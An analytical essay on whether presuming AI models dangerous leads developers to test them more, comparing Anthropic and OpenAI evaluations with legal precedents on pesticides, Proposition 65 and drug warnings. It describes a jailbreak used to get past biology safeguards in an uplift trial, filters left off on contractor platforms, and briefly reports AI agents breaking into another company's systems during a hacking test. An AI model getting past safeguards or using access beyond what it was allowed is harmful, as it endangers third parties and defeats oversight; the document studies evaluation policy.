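To judge a safeguard, a developer needs to know what happens when it fails. Anthropic tested this in 2025 with an uplift trial. Twenty-four people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had a model with no safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a jailbreak written by an expert.

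The people with the jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet, even with an extra day that Anthropic gave them because of technical problems. The people with the unguarded model did significantly better than both groups. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak got past the filters but left the model much less useful, and cautioned that other jailbreaks might not have the same effect. Eight people per group is too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the jailbreak.

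The jailbreak group's poor plans are evidence about the safeguards only because the unguarded model did help people. Comparing the unguarded model with the internet is an ordinary capability test, and Anthropic had used earlier versions of the same trial to assess Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. A developer that gives up such trials to concentrate on safeguards therefore loses one of its best ways to check those safeguards.

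Automated tests of the filters depend on the model's capability in a similar way. In some of them, Anthropic counted an attack as successful if the answer contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Half the detail from a much more capable model could be more dangerous than a full answer from an older one. In February 2026, Anthropic still described its evidence that jailbreaks weaken a model as "limited testing". The uplift results it gave then were for Opus 4, because it had not run the trial on Opus 4.6.

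A model's capability also affects how much its developer should spend on protection. In the invented example, halving the filters' failure rate saved $5m because the model had a 50% chance of being dangerous. If the chance were 10%, the same improvement would save only $1m, less than its $2m cost. So a test could be worth buying if it could change how much the developer spends on improving the filters, even if no result would make the developer remove them.

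In 2026, Anthropic had to work out the consequences of a failure in its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 the biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Stein-Perlman had questioned in 2025 whether companies always kept their filters on.

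Anthropic used another model to search the conversations, and its staff read the most worrying ones that hadn't come from its own teams or deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its February estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, because it now thought similar gaps elsewhere were more likely.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the lapse had increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reasoning assumes that a novice needs weeks or months of help to make a weapon. Anthropic acknowledges it has no confident view on whether a single session could be enough, for example to produce a plan that someone could follow without the model. An uplift trial comparing one session with several weeks of access would test that assumption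 directly.

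## The view that a presumption of danger can make developers test

A precautionary designation might also make a developer test more. If treating a model as dangerous is expensive, and good evidence of safety would end the expense, the developer has a reason to produce that evidence. Legal scholars developed this argument for contracts and pollution. Several US legal rules presume that a product is dangerous until someone shows otherwise. Some have led to large studies, while others have mostly led to warning labels.

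### How a harsh rule draws out information

A "penalty default" is a rule that applies unless people arrange something else, and that is harsh enough to make at least one of them want to. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) takes the term from the contract theorists Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, whose main example was an English case from 1854. A miller had sued a carrier for the profits he lost when a replacement crankshaft arrived late. The court ruled that he could recover them only if the carrier had known about his special circumstances. That rule gives customers with a lot at stake a reason to tell the carrier beforehand, whereas they could keep quiet and pass on the risk if carriers automatically owed all lost profits.

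Karkkainen extends the idea to environmental law. A regulator must normally show that a chemical is harmful before restricting it, so a manufacturer that studies its own product may only give the regulator grounds to act. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that this helps explain why so little is known about industrial hazards. The law doesn't require firms to assess the harm they might cause, and it penalises those that do with more regulation. Presuming harm reverses the incentive, because not knowing now puts the firm at a disadvantage. The firm might respond by disclosing what it already knows or by running new studies. For AI, the rule would have to prompt new studies, since a developer that presumes its model is dangerous usually doesn't know whether it is.

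A presumption of danger gives developers a reason to pay for tests only if evidence can lift it and there is a test that would convince whoever decides. The presumption must also burden developers enough that the expected saving from a clearance exceeds the cost of the test.

The Endangered Species Act shows how much the burden matters. The act bars US landowners from harming protected animals, including by damaging their habitat. Since 1982, landowners have been able to get a permit by submitting a satisfactory conservation plan. For years, few tried. A plan usually cost more than the owner expected to gain from it, the permit was uncertain, and enforcement was so patchy that many could quietly carry on without one. Under the Clinton administration, the government moved to protect the California gnatcatcher, a songbird living on land that developers wanted in three fast-growing counties.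 Landowners now risked losing the use of that land if they had no permit, so they began to negotiate. By September 2001, there were more than 360 plans nationwide, covering 30 million acres, and they required detailed information about species and vegetation.

A heavy burden can also discourage people from gathering information. US federal agencies must write a long environmental impact statement before they do anything that would significantly affect the environment. Many avoid this by adding measures that bring the expected effects below "significant", and courts have accepted the practice. Karkkainen notes that environmentalists and some legal scholars see it as a dodge, because the law was meant to produce the information. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it adds filters instead of finding out what its model can do.

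### Proposition 65 and the cheap label

California's Proposition 65, which voters adopted in 1986, looks like a good way to make firms test. A business with at least ten employees must warn people it exposes to any chemical the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. It can skip the warning if it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For cancer, that means no more than one extra case among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. A business that fails to give a required warning can face penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue.

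The burden of proof is heavy. When campaigners sued dentists for failing to warn patients about mercury in fillings, the court ruled that the dentists had to prove the risk was insignificant, even though the campaigners had offered no evidence that the exposure was harmful.

But a business can avoid the problem by putting up a warning. The state agency that runs the scheme, the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), discourages needless warnings, but acknowledges in *What if there is no safe harbor level?* that working out people's exposure "can be very complex". The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told OEHHA that companies often warn "out of an abundance of caution" to avoid a trial at which each side brings its own experts (CalChamber, 2014). Toro's *California Proposition 65 Warning Information*, part of an equipment manual, describes warnings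 based on the presence of a listed chemical "without attempting to evaluate the exposure".

Customers can't tell from the label on an untested product whether it is more dangerous than the one next to it. In December 2024, California tightened its rules for short labels, which must now name at least one chemical, a change that CalChamber's *Proposition 65* criticizes. A firm can still comply by knowing what is in its product, without measuring how much of any chemical reaches people.

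The law has worked better on factory pollution, where a warning gives less protection from lawsuits. A factory owner can't easily tell who is breathing the fumes, or whether a newspaper notice has reached them all, and plaintiffs have successfully challenged such notices. OEHHA can remove the uncertainty by setting an exposure level below which no warning is needed. Karkkainen reports that this gave companies an unusual reason to supply their regulator with data on toxicity and exposure. Within about a decade, California had set nearly 300 levels without a legal challenge, much faster than conventional regulation would have.

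Progress then seems to have stalled. The list has grown to roughly 900 substances, but CalChamber still counts about 300 with a set level. In *What does California's new OEHHA director envision for Prop 65*, DeMuro (2025) reports that the agency's incoming head wants more capacity to develop these levels. Firms may be willing to provide evidence, but the state needs enough staff to assess it.

Companies can also remove the chemical. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* describes a study in which companies consistently told researchers they would rather do this than post a warning. The Hill's *California disclosure law prompting manufacturers to shift away from toxic compounds* reports that the researchers interviewed 32 business leaders, and about 78% said the law had led to changes in their products. A label must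 therefore reduce a firm's sales or add to its legal risk. One of the law's authors credits it with an 85% fall in California's air emissions of carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally, although other regulations may explain some of the difference.

These firms made their products safer without finding out how dangerous the old ones had been. An AI developer could do something similar by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data, but would still need a test to show that the model hadn't learned the material anyway.

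Under Proposition 65, businesses pay for the labels, the reformulation and much of the data. The state pays for setting the levels that separate safe exposures from risky ones, but these levels cover only about a third of the listed substances.

### The tenfold safety factor for pesticides

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 created a presumption of danger that evidence can partly or fully lift. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets limits on pesticide residue in food, had usually capped human exposure at a hundredth of the dose that appeared safe in animals. The act added a tenfold margin to protect infants and children, which lowers the cap to a thousandth. The EPA may use a different margin only if "reliable data" show that it would be safe.

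The EPA often finds that they do. *Children and Pesticides* (2000), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, covers the first 105 decisions. A later GAO audit covers 412 decisions made between 1996 and 2012.

| Extra margin for children | Decisions by March 2000 | Decisions from 1996 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 (53%) | 251 (61%) |
| Threefold | 23 (22%) | 57 (14%) |
| Tenfold | 21 (20%) | 89 (22%) |
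| More than tenfold | 5 (5%) | 12 (3%) |
| Other | 0 | 3 (under 1%) |

In the longer period, the EPA removed the extra margin or cut it to threefold in three quarters of its decisions. Its officials told GAO that they consider whether the data on toxicity and exposure are complete, and whether fetuses and infants are especially sensitive to the pesticide. Manufacturers submit most of the studies, and EPA scientists check them.

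These figures don't show that the presumption caused much new testing. Two of the most useful animal studies, one on development before birth and the other on reproduction over two generations, were already required for any pesticide used on food. A manufacturer that had met the ordinary requirements might have had most of the data it needed. The presumption gave it a reason to fill any gaps, but not always a strong enough one. In 2005, the EPA put a threefold margin on the fungicide thiophanate-methyl because its toxicity data were incomplete. In 2014, the EPA was still applying that margin to long-term dietary exposure because it had no study of the effects on the developing thyroid.

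The extra margin is often not a great burden. An assessment in Consumer Reports (2013) calls it "of little consequence" for pesticides of modest risk. If people already eat far less of a pesticide than the stricter cap allows, the manufacturer gains little by having the margin removed. By April 2000, the EPA had reassessed 1,833 residue limits under the new rules and left 77.5% of them unchanged. Officials told GAO that many of the old limits were already cautious enough to pass. In some other cases, manufacturers gave up the right to use a pesticide on a particular crop because sales didn't justify the cost of more tests and fees.

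The process did separate products, though partly by how well manufacturers had studied them. Naidenko (2020), in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor*, reviewed the EPA's assessments of 59 pesticides from 2011 to 2019. Twelve were organophosphates, insecticides that can impair the nervous system, and 11 of those kept the full tenfold margin. The EPA had decided in 2015 to keep that margin for the whole class, which resembles the way AI developers carry a designation over from one model to the next. Among the other 47 pesticides, the EPA applied an extra margin to 4 of the 31 it assessed for short-term dietary exposure and 5 of the 41 it assessed for long-term exposure, mainly because data were missing or uncertain.

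The exception was chlorpyrifos, and it shows the risk of relying on a manufacturer's evidence. The EPA kept the tenfold margin for it in 2016 but dropped the margin the next year, citing a study from the pesticide's manufacturer, Dow AgroSciences, that compared young and adult rats. The EPA considered the study well designed. Naidenko, of the advocacy organisation Environmental Working Group, objects that it was unpublished and not peer-reviewed, and that studies of children had found harm. A company that gains from a clearance has a reason to test, but also to choose the test its product is most likely to pass.

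Outsiders can only partly correct for this. In *Natural Res. Def. Council v. EPA*, an appeals court struck down part of a 2008 order on another pesticide because the agency hadn't explained why it left out the tenfold margin in some scenarios. The ruling gives the EPA a reason to justify each exception. However, most of the eight experts GAO consulted said some of the evidence behind such decisions was confidential business information. That keeps critics from checking the evidence and rivals from learning from it.

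Decisions about the margin can take years. EPA scientists recommended a tenfold margin for the fungicide tebuconazole in 1998, and the agency settled on a threefold one in 2008 after an unpublished reanalysis of the toxicity studies. Manufacturers can wait that long because the chemical doesn't change in the meantime.

### Boxed drug warnings and the trials that removed them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts its most prominent warnings in a box on a drug's label. In two cases, it also ordered the manufacturers to run large trials and removed the warnings when the results came in.

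One case concerned long-acting beta agonists, asthma drugs that relax the muscles around the airways. Taking one without an inhaled steroid increases the risk of dying from asthma. In 2011 the FDA ordered GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and AstraZeneca to test whether their products combining the two drugs carry the same danger, by comparing them with steroids alone (FDA, 2017). Four trials followed 41,297 patients for six months each.

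The trials had to be that large because the harm was rare. In the three trials of adults and adolescents, 116 of 17,537 patients on a combination had a serious asthma event, compared with 105 of 17,552 on a steroid alone. The risk ratio was 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.44. This makes a large increase in risk unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the combinations add no risk. Each of these trials had to rule out a doubling of the risk. The children's trial had to rule out only a 2.7-fold increase, and its result was compatible with the risk having more than doubled. The companies had definite standards to meet, and all four trials met them.

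In December 2017, more than six years after ordering the trials, the FDA removed the boxed warning from the combinations but kept it on the single-ingredient drugs, so the trials had separated the products. A fifth trial ended early when Novartis withdrew its drug from the US market, and produced no comparable result.

The second case was varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. In 2009, after reports of serious changes in mood and behaviour, the FDA added a boxed warning and ordered a trial, later known as EAGLES. Pfizer, the maker of varenicline, ran it with GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of a competing drug, bupropion. The trial lasted from November 2011 to January 2015, according to *Medication-assisted quit rates in participants with smoking-related diseases in EAGLES*. It compared the two drugs with nicotine patches and a placebo in more than 8,000 smokers, about half of whom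 had a psychiatric diagnosis.

The FDA (2016) reports that, among people with no psychiatric diagnosis, 3.1% of those on varenicline had significant psychiatric side effects, compared with 4.1% on placebo. Among people with a diagnosis, the rates were 12.2% for varenicline, 11.8% for bupropion and 9.5% for placebo. The agency found no meaningful difference between the two drugs and removed the warning about these side effects from both, seven years after imposing it. Although EAGLES didn't separate the products, it showed that people with a psychiatric diagnosis were at greater risk.

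Pfizer had already tried to settle the question more cheaply by pooling 18 earlier trials with 8,521 patients. Other researchers had studied the records of tens of thousands of varenicline users. None of this work found an increased risk, but the FDA (2015) concluded that it was too limited to be reliable, partly because it didn't cover all the side effects that patients had reported.

The warning may have distorted some of this evidence, because doctors who had heard about the danger may have avoided giving varenicline to patients with a history of mental illness, which would have made the drug look safer than it was. In October 2014, 11 of 18 expert advisers voted to keep the warning until EAGLES was complete, as MDedge's *FDA panel supports retaining Chantix boxed warning* reports. Two years later, with the results available, 10 of 19 voted to remove it and four to modify it, according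 to The Hospitalist.

These are the clearest examples of a precaution followed by a decisive test, but they are weak evidence that the precaution caused the test, because the FDA ordered the companies to run the trials. Nobody knows whether Pfizer would have paid for a trial of 8,000 people just to remove the warning. The cases are also unusual. Drug Topics' *A Boxed Warning Goes Away* points out that the FDA adds boxed warnings far more often than it removes them.

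### What carries over to AI

In all these cases, someone other than the manufacturer had to accept the evidence. Pfizer, for example, couldn't rewrite its own boxed warning. An AI developer usually designates its own models as high-risk and decides when to lift the designation. It can name evidence that would change its mind, as Anthropic did for Opus 4 and OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. But a developer that finds the burden too heavy can reduce it without new evidence, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its security standard just before it had to comply. The pressure to test would be stronger if an AI developer needed an outsider's approval to lift a designation.

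The burden also tends to be heaviest where a model is least likely to pass. Cybersecurity filters can be costly, but even OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold in that area, so a better test would be unlikely to clear them. A small model is more likely to pass in biology, but extending existing filters to it costs little. As with a Proposition 65 label, applying the filters then costs less than finding out whether they are needed. Filters do reduce the danger, though, which makes applying them without testing easier to defend.

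A convincing test is also harder to find for AI than for drugs. The FDA could count hospital admissions and deaths, whereas AI testers have to rely on proxies. Safeguards make ordinary use less informative, much as the varenicline warning did. When filters block requests for help with weapons, a developer can't learn from those requests how much the model would have helped.

A more basic problem is that an AI model may not be in use long enough for a test to recover its cost. Suppose a precaution costs a company $10m a year, and a $20m trial would take three years and have a 50% chance of clearing the product. If the product is a drug with ten years of sales left, clearance would save seven years of that cost. The expected saving is $35m, so the trial is worth running. An AI model due to be replaced in six months would be gone before the trial ended. Even if a test took only one month, it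 would leave five months of savings, and the expected saving would be about $2.1m.

A clearance also lasts longer for a chemical than for an AI model. The EPA has to review each pesticide only once every 15 years. An AI developer can't carry a clearance over to a more capable successor, so it would have to keep paying for new ones.

One way to reduce the repeated cost may be to follow the model of Proposition 65's exposure levels. California sets a level for each chemical rather than for each product, so a firm with a new product only has to measure how much of the chemical people will absorb from it. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agreed test and passing score, which developers could use for each new model as long as the test still separated dangerous models from safe ones.

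## Has testing fallen since models were designated?

The documents developers publish with their models suggest that testing has changed more than it has fallen. Within six months of designating Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stopped reporting weapons-planning trials with novices, and by October 2026 it was designating a small model after automated tests alone. Over the same period, it kept testing its largest models for the next threshold up. OpenAI built a new test for a model that might have reached Critical in cybersecurity and had an answer in under four weeks.

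The table compares what the two companies reported. It covers cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, biology and cybersecurity for GPT-5.5 Instant, and biology and chemistry for the Claude models. "Red teaming" means having people act as attackers to see how much harmful help they can get from a model.

| Model | Date | Designation | Automated tests | Human studies | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
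| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Precautionary for Opus 4, none for Sonnet 4 | Seven, one of them graded by hand | Uplift trial with novices; expert red teaming | Deloitte |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | ASL-3 | Seven | Uplift trial with PhD-level experts; expert red teaming | Deloitte; a US government centre |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | High in biology and cybersecurity | Four in biology, three in cybersecurity | None reported | None reported |
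| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | CB-1 | Three for CB-1, two for CB-2 | Expert and non-expert red teaming; tabletop exercise | Frontier Design Group; Dyno Therapeutics |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Public and private benchmarks, one of them new | Expert-led assessments | Planned in August |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | CB-1 | Four for CB-1, at least one for CB-2 | None | None reported |

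The counts are rough, since one test may consist of two long tasks and another of hundreds of questions. They also leave out anything the companies did not publish. Anthropic withholds some of its biology thresholds and results because it considers them too sensitive.

### The trial that separated two models

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether either of two new models needed the ASL-3 protections. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Sonnet 4 without safeguards scored 42%, about 1.7 times as high, and those who had Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high.

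Anthropic judged that a multiple of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but so close that Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4, which was well below 2.8.

This is a rare published case of an expensive test helping a developer treat two models differently. The test was imprecise. The groups were small, the margins of error for the two models just overlapped, and participants used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one. A larger trial might have cleared Opus 4 too, or shown that it was more dangerous than it seemed.

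Some of the cheaper tests also separated the models. On one long virology task, where a score above 80% counted as evidence of the danger, Opus 4 scored 83% and Sonnet 4 scored 55%. Others did not help to tell the models apart. Each model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic already regarded the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, as saturated. The older Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored human virologists on that test.

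By November, Anthropic had dropped the trial with novices. For Opus 4.5, it reported a different trial aimed at the next threshold, which then concerned help for a state weapons programme with moderate resources. PhD-level experts had four days to write a protocol for a difficult virology task. Opus 4.5 multiplied their scores by 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had registered in advance as an important signal. Protocols written with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18, compared with 8.4 for those written with Opus 4 in an earlier, shorter trial.

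Anthropic also had an expert red-team the model for two days, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, red-teamed it over a week. Anthropic was evidently still willing to pay for human studies, but it now ran them to test for a different threshold. It did not yet know whether the model had reached that threshold, and the answer would affect which safeguards the company needed.

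### The unanswered question about Opus 4

When Anthropic released Opus 4 under provisional protections, it said it was "still evaluating" whether the model needed them (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published an answer. In November 2025, it attributed the ASL-3 protections on Opus 4.5 to "the model's demonstrated capabilities", which sounds more like a finding than a precaution. But in September 2026, sixteen months after the release of Opus 4, the designation still rested on a presumption. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" its earlier models as passing it.

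Anthropic made some effort to resolve the uncertainty by supporting the long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous and arrived after stronger models had come out. Part of the reason for the silence is therefore that biology trials are slow. The answer had also lost much of its practical value by then, because clearing Opus 4 would have removed the filters from an ageing model while every large successor kept them.

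The system card for Mythos 5.1 contains something close to a general policy on when to stop testing. For models that don't push the frontier, Anthropic may leave out costly work such as uplift trials because it is "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment", which is the value-of-information argument. The company adds that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant protections are in place. It could do so without testing less, but outsiders who see only the published discussion would struggle to tell whether testing had fallen.

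The policy also reverses the one from February 2026, when Anthropic reserved uplift trials for models below the frontier. By September, it treated being below the frontier as a reason to skip them. It designates large models CB-1 without a trial. If Anthropic continues both practices, no model will have a trial that could show whether it is above CB-1.

What remains at that threshold is a set of three older automated tests, which SecureBio and other outside organisations developed or helped to develop. The tests now reveal little about the difference between one large model and another:

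- On the two long virology tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 81% and 87% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 4.5 had scored slightly higher on both ten months earlier, although the scoring may have changed in between.
- On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, against an expert average of 22%. Anthropic had recently updated the software that runs this test, and the update reversed the order of two other models. Opus 5 had been ahead of Mythos 5 by 59% to 56%, and is now behind by 55% to 59%.
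- On a test of whether a model can get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether a design would work.

Anthropic concluded from these results only that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold", which it could also have said of Opus 4.

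### More work on the next threshold

The CB-2 evidence for Mythos 5.1 is much fuller. Anthropic asked panels of specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model was no better than a textbook or simple search, and a 4 meant it was comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

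The chemistry panel is new. In both 2025 reports, Anthropic stated that it ran no chemical evaluations of its own and prioritized biology. In this respect its testing became broader after designation, although a panel of three people who disagree so sharply can't give precise measurements.

Anthropic also commissioned a tabletop exercise from Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely closed the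 gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

That result counts somewhat against placing the model below CB-2, since the threshold concerns whether a model can replace rare experts. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But all five teams had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how they would have done without it. Anthropic gave more weight to the red teaming. Red teamers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, reassured them about plans that wouldn't work, and made errors that only an expert would catch.

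Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with people on a task from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Participants receive a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, then predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Over eight attempts, Mythos 5.1 did better on average than three quarters of these people at designing sequences and better than nine tenths at predicting scores. One attempt beat the best human prediction. A second Dyno test, on whether altered versions of a harmless virus would assemble properly, has no human comparison.

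Anthropic has also done more to maintain the RNA task than the CB-1 tests. When the original measures stopped showing much difference between recent models, it began to report two more that did: how well a model predicts the top 5% of sequences, and the quality of its typical design rather than its best one. Adding measures takes little work and lets an old test separate models again, and Anthropic did it for a task that bore on a decision it still had to make.

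This effort also has limits. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than the RNA task, which dates from 28 May. Anthropic released Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the three months after that date. The reviewers also estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic allowed the model, so the model might do better with more.

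The tests involving people had also changed. Anthropic lists "uplift trials" among its methods for Mythos 5.1, but the results it gives are experts' ratings and the tabletop exercise. For Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, it reported comparisons between people who had the model and people who didn't, but it reports no such comparison for Mythos 5.1. Ratings are quicker to collect than such comparisons, but they depend much more on who does the rating.

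### Small models

In October 2025, Anthropic still treated its small models differently from its large ones. The Decoder reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 was released under ASL-2 protections, which are lighter than the ASL-3 protections on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. A year later, Anthropic treated Haiku 5.5 as CB-1. It said it had used only automated tests, without human experts or participants, because the model was "not at the frontier".

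That is a good reason to skip human studies for CB-2, since Anthropic had already placed stronger models below that threshold, but not for CB-1, because presuming that stronger models reach a threshold doesn't show whether a weaker one does. On four automated tests, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, but lower than Opus 5. Anthropic had also given those two models CB-1 protections, but the scores don't show whether any of the three reaches the CB-1 threshold.

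Haiku 5.5 may well deserve the designation. Small models have improved quickly, and one that matches a mid-sized model from three months earlier can't be dismissed as weak. But Anthropic's tests can't confirm that Haiku 5.5 is more dangerous than Haiku 4.5, and the company chose not to run the kind of study that had cleared Sonnet 4.

OpenAI reported more for its own everyday model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives results for seven tests, four in biology and three in cybersecurity:

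| Test | Result for GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the expert mark of 22.1%, like every model compared |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Below the expert mark of 54%, like every model compared |
| Tacit knowledge | Just above the mark of 80% if refusals count as correct, below it if they don't |
| TroubleshootingBench | Below the expert mark of 36.4% and below the other models |
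| Professional hacking challenges | Between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| CVE-Bench, on flaws in web applications | Between the same two models |
| Simulated company networks | Passed 10 of 13 scenarios; GPT-5.5 Thinking passed 12 |

In cybersecurity, the results informed the designation. The new model closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI already treated as High. On the simulated networks, GPT-5.5 Instant was clearly weaker than GPT-5.5 Thinking, particularly on long tasks, so this test could still distinguish between models.

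The biology results support the High designation less clearly, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it used them to reach that decision. The model missed the expert mark on two tests, and whether it reached the mark on a third depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Other models that OpenAI treated as High also missed the mark on ProtocolQA, so these results don't show that the model was safe. But it is hard to see what score on these four tests would have led to a different decision.

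Testing effort also doesn't appear to have declined between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5, which OpenAI had designated nine months earlier without definitive evidence. For GPT-5, OpenAI went beyond the standard model and ran its biology tests at a setting that uses more computing power on each question, because the model was close to the High threshold. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it ran the cybersecurity tests at a much higher level of reasoning than customers would get. In both cases it was looking for the most the model could do, even though the safeguards would be in place anyway.

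OpenAI skipped one set of tests, on whether GPT-5.5 Instant could speed up AI research, because the model was less capable overall than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI wasn't presuming the model was dangerous, since it considered it below High in that area. A simple count of missing tests would therefore mix tests skipped because a model is presumed dangerous with tests skipped because a stronger related model has already passed.

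The same document gives a little evidence that effort moves from testing whether a model needs safeguards to testing whether the safeguards work. In the hardest set of artificial conversations about biology, GPT-5.5 Instant avoided a harmful answer only 48% of the time on its own, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. After seeing this, OpenAI retested both models with the automated monitors that watch conversations, and the figures rose to 92% and 95%.

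### How OpenAI reached a decision on Astra

The strongest evidence that developers will still pay for a difficult test comes from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI made the case public on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, the company had concluded from experts' assessments and the previous few days' tests that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

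A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had never classified a model as Critical in cybersecurity.

OpenAI began to act as though Astra might have reached the threshold. This was in effect a precautionary designation, at a higher level than any before. The company isolated the model's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

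OpenAI then tested whether the precaution was justified. Because ExploitBench had become too easy for Astra, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. All 20 had become public between June and August. Astra turned them into working attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing much less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

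The new benchmark separated Astra from Sol, but it couldn't establish on its own that Astra was Critical. It started from known flaws in one piece of software, whereas the definition of Critical concerns unknown flaws in many systems. In the expert-led assessments, which came closer to that definition, Astra discovered new flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into complete attacks on each. On 1 September, 25 days after announcing its doubt, OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold. It released Astra two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

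For both Opus 4 and Astra, the developer at first couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold. The question was still open after 16 months for Opus 4, but was settled in less than a month for Astra. Part of the difference is technical. A working attack on a browser proves that a model can produce one, and testers can check it safely on their own computers, but nobody can run the equivalent check for a biological weapon.

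OpenAI also had more to gain than Anthropic from tests that cleared its model. It was delaying parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at launch, and it limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. If the tests had put Astra safely below Critical, OpenAI could have relaxed some of these measures. Anthropic would have gained little by clearing one more model at CB-1.

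OpenAI didn't say that it tested Astra to avoid these costs, and it had other reasons to look closely. Earlier in the summer, its agents had broken into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face, during a hacking test. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks as a result. After that, OpenAI might have wanted to know exactly what its next model could do, whatever the effect on the launch.

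### What explains the change

Some tests have been dropped because models saturated them. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 scored above the cutoffs on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, and Anthropic said the tests were no longer useful for ruling out that a model had reached the threshold. By September 2026, Anthropic had stopped running them.

Designation may have contributed even there. In the same November document, Anthropic wrote that it no longer expected the results to be "load-bearing", because it had promised to write sabotage reports for all its more capable models and so would comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases". It still planned to improve the tests, and to some extent it did. It now uses a test built from engineering problems that its own staff have solved, and reports that Opus 5.5 scores 55.8%. A model able to replace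 its researchers would be expected to score about 85%, so scores can still rise. By this time the question was whether models crossed a higher threshold, which Anthropic hadn't yet settled by default.

Saturation can't explain why Anthropic dropped the CB-1 trial with novices. The trial wasn't saturated, since people using Opus 4 averaged 63% and every participant made at least one critical failure. Anthropic also kept running the Virology Capabilities Test, which it had called saturated in the same report. Cost explains this pattern better. Unlike a trial with dozens of people, an automated test is cheap enough to repeat even when the result won't matter.

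Faster releases are a plausible cause of the more recent gaps. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Opus 5 on 24 July, then Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September and Haiku 5.5 in October. Running a new human trial for each of the seven models would have been very difficult. This may be why Anthropic reported expert ratings for Mythos 5.1 rather than another controlled comparison.

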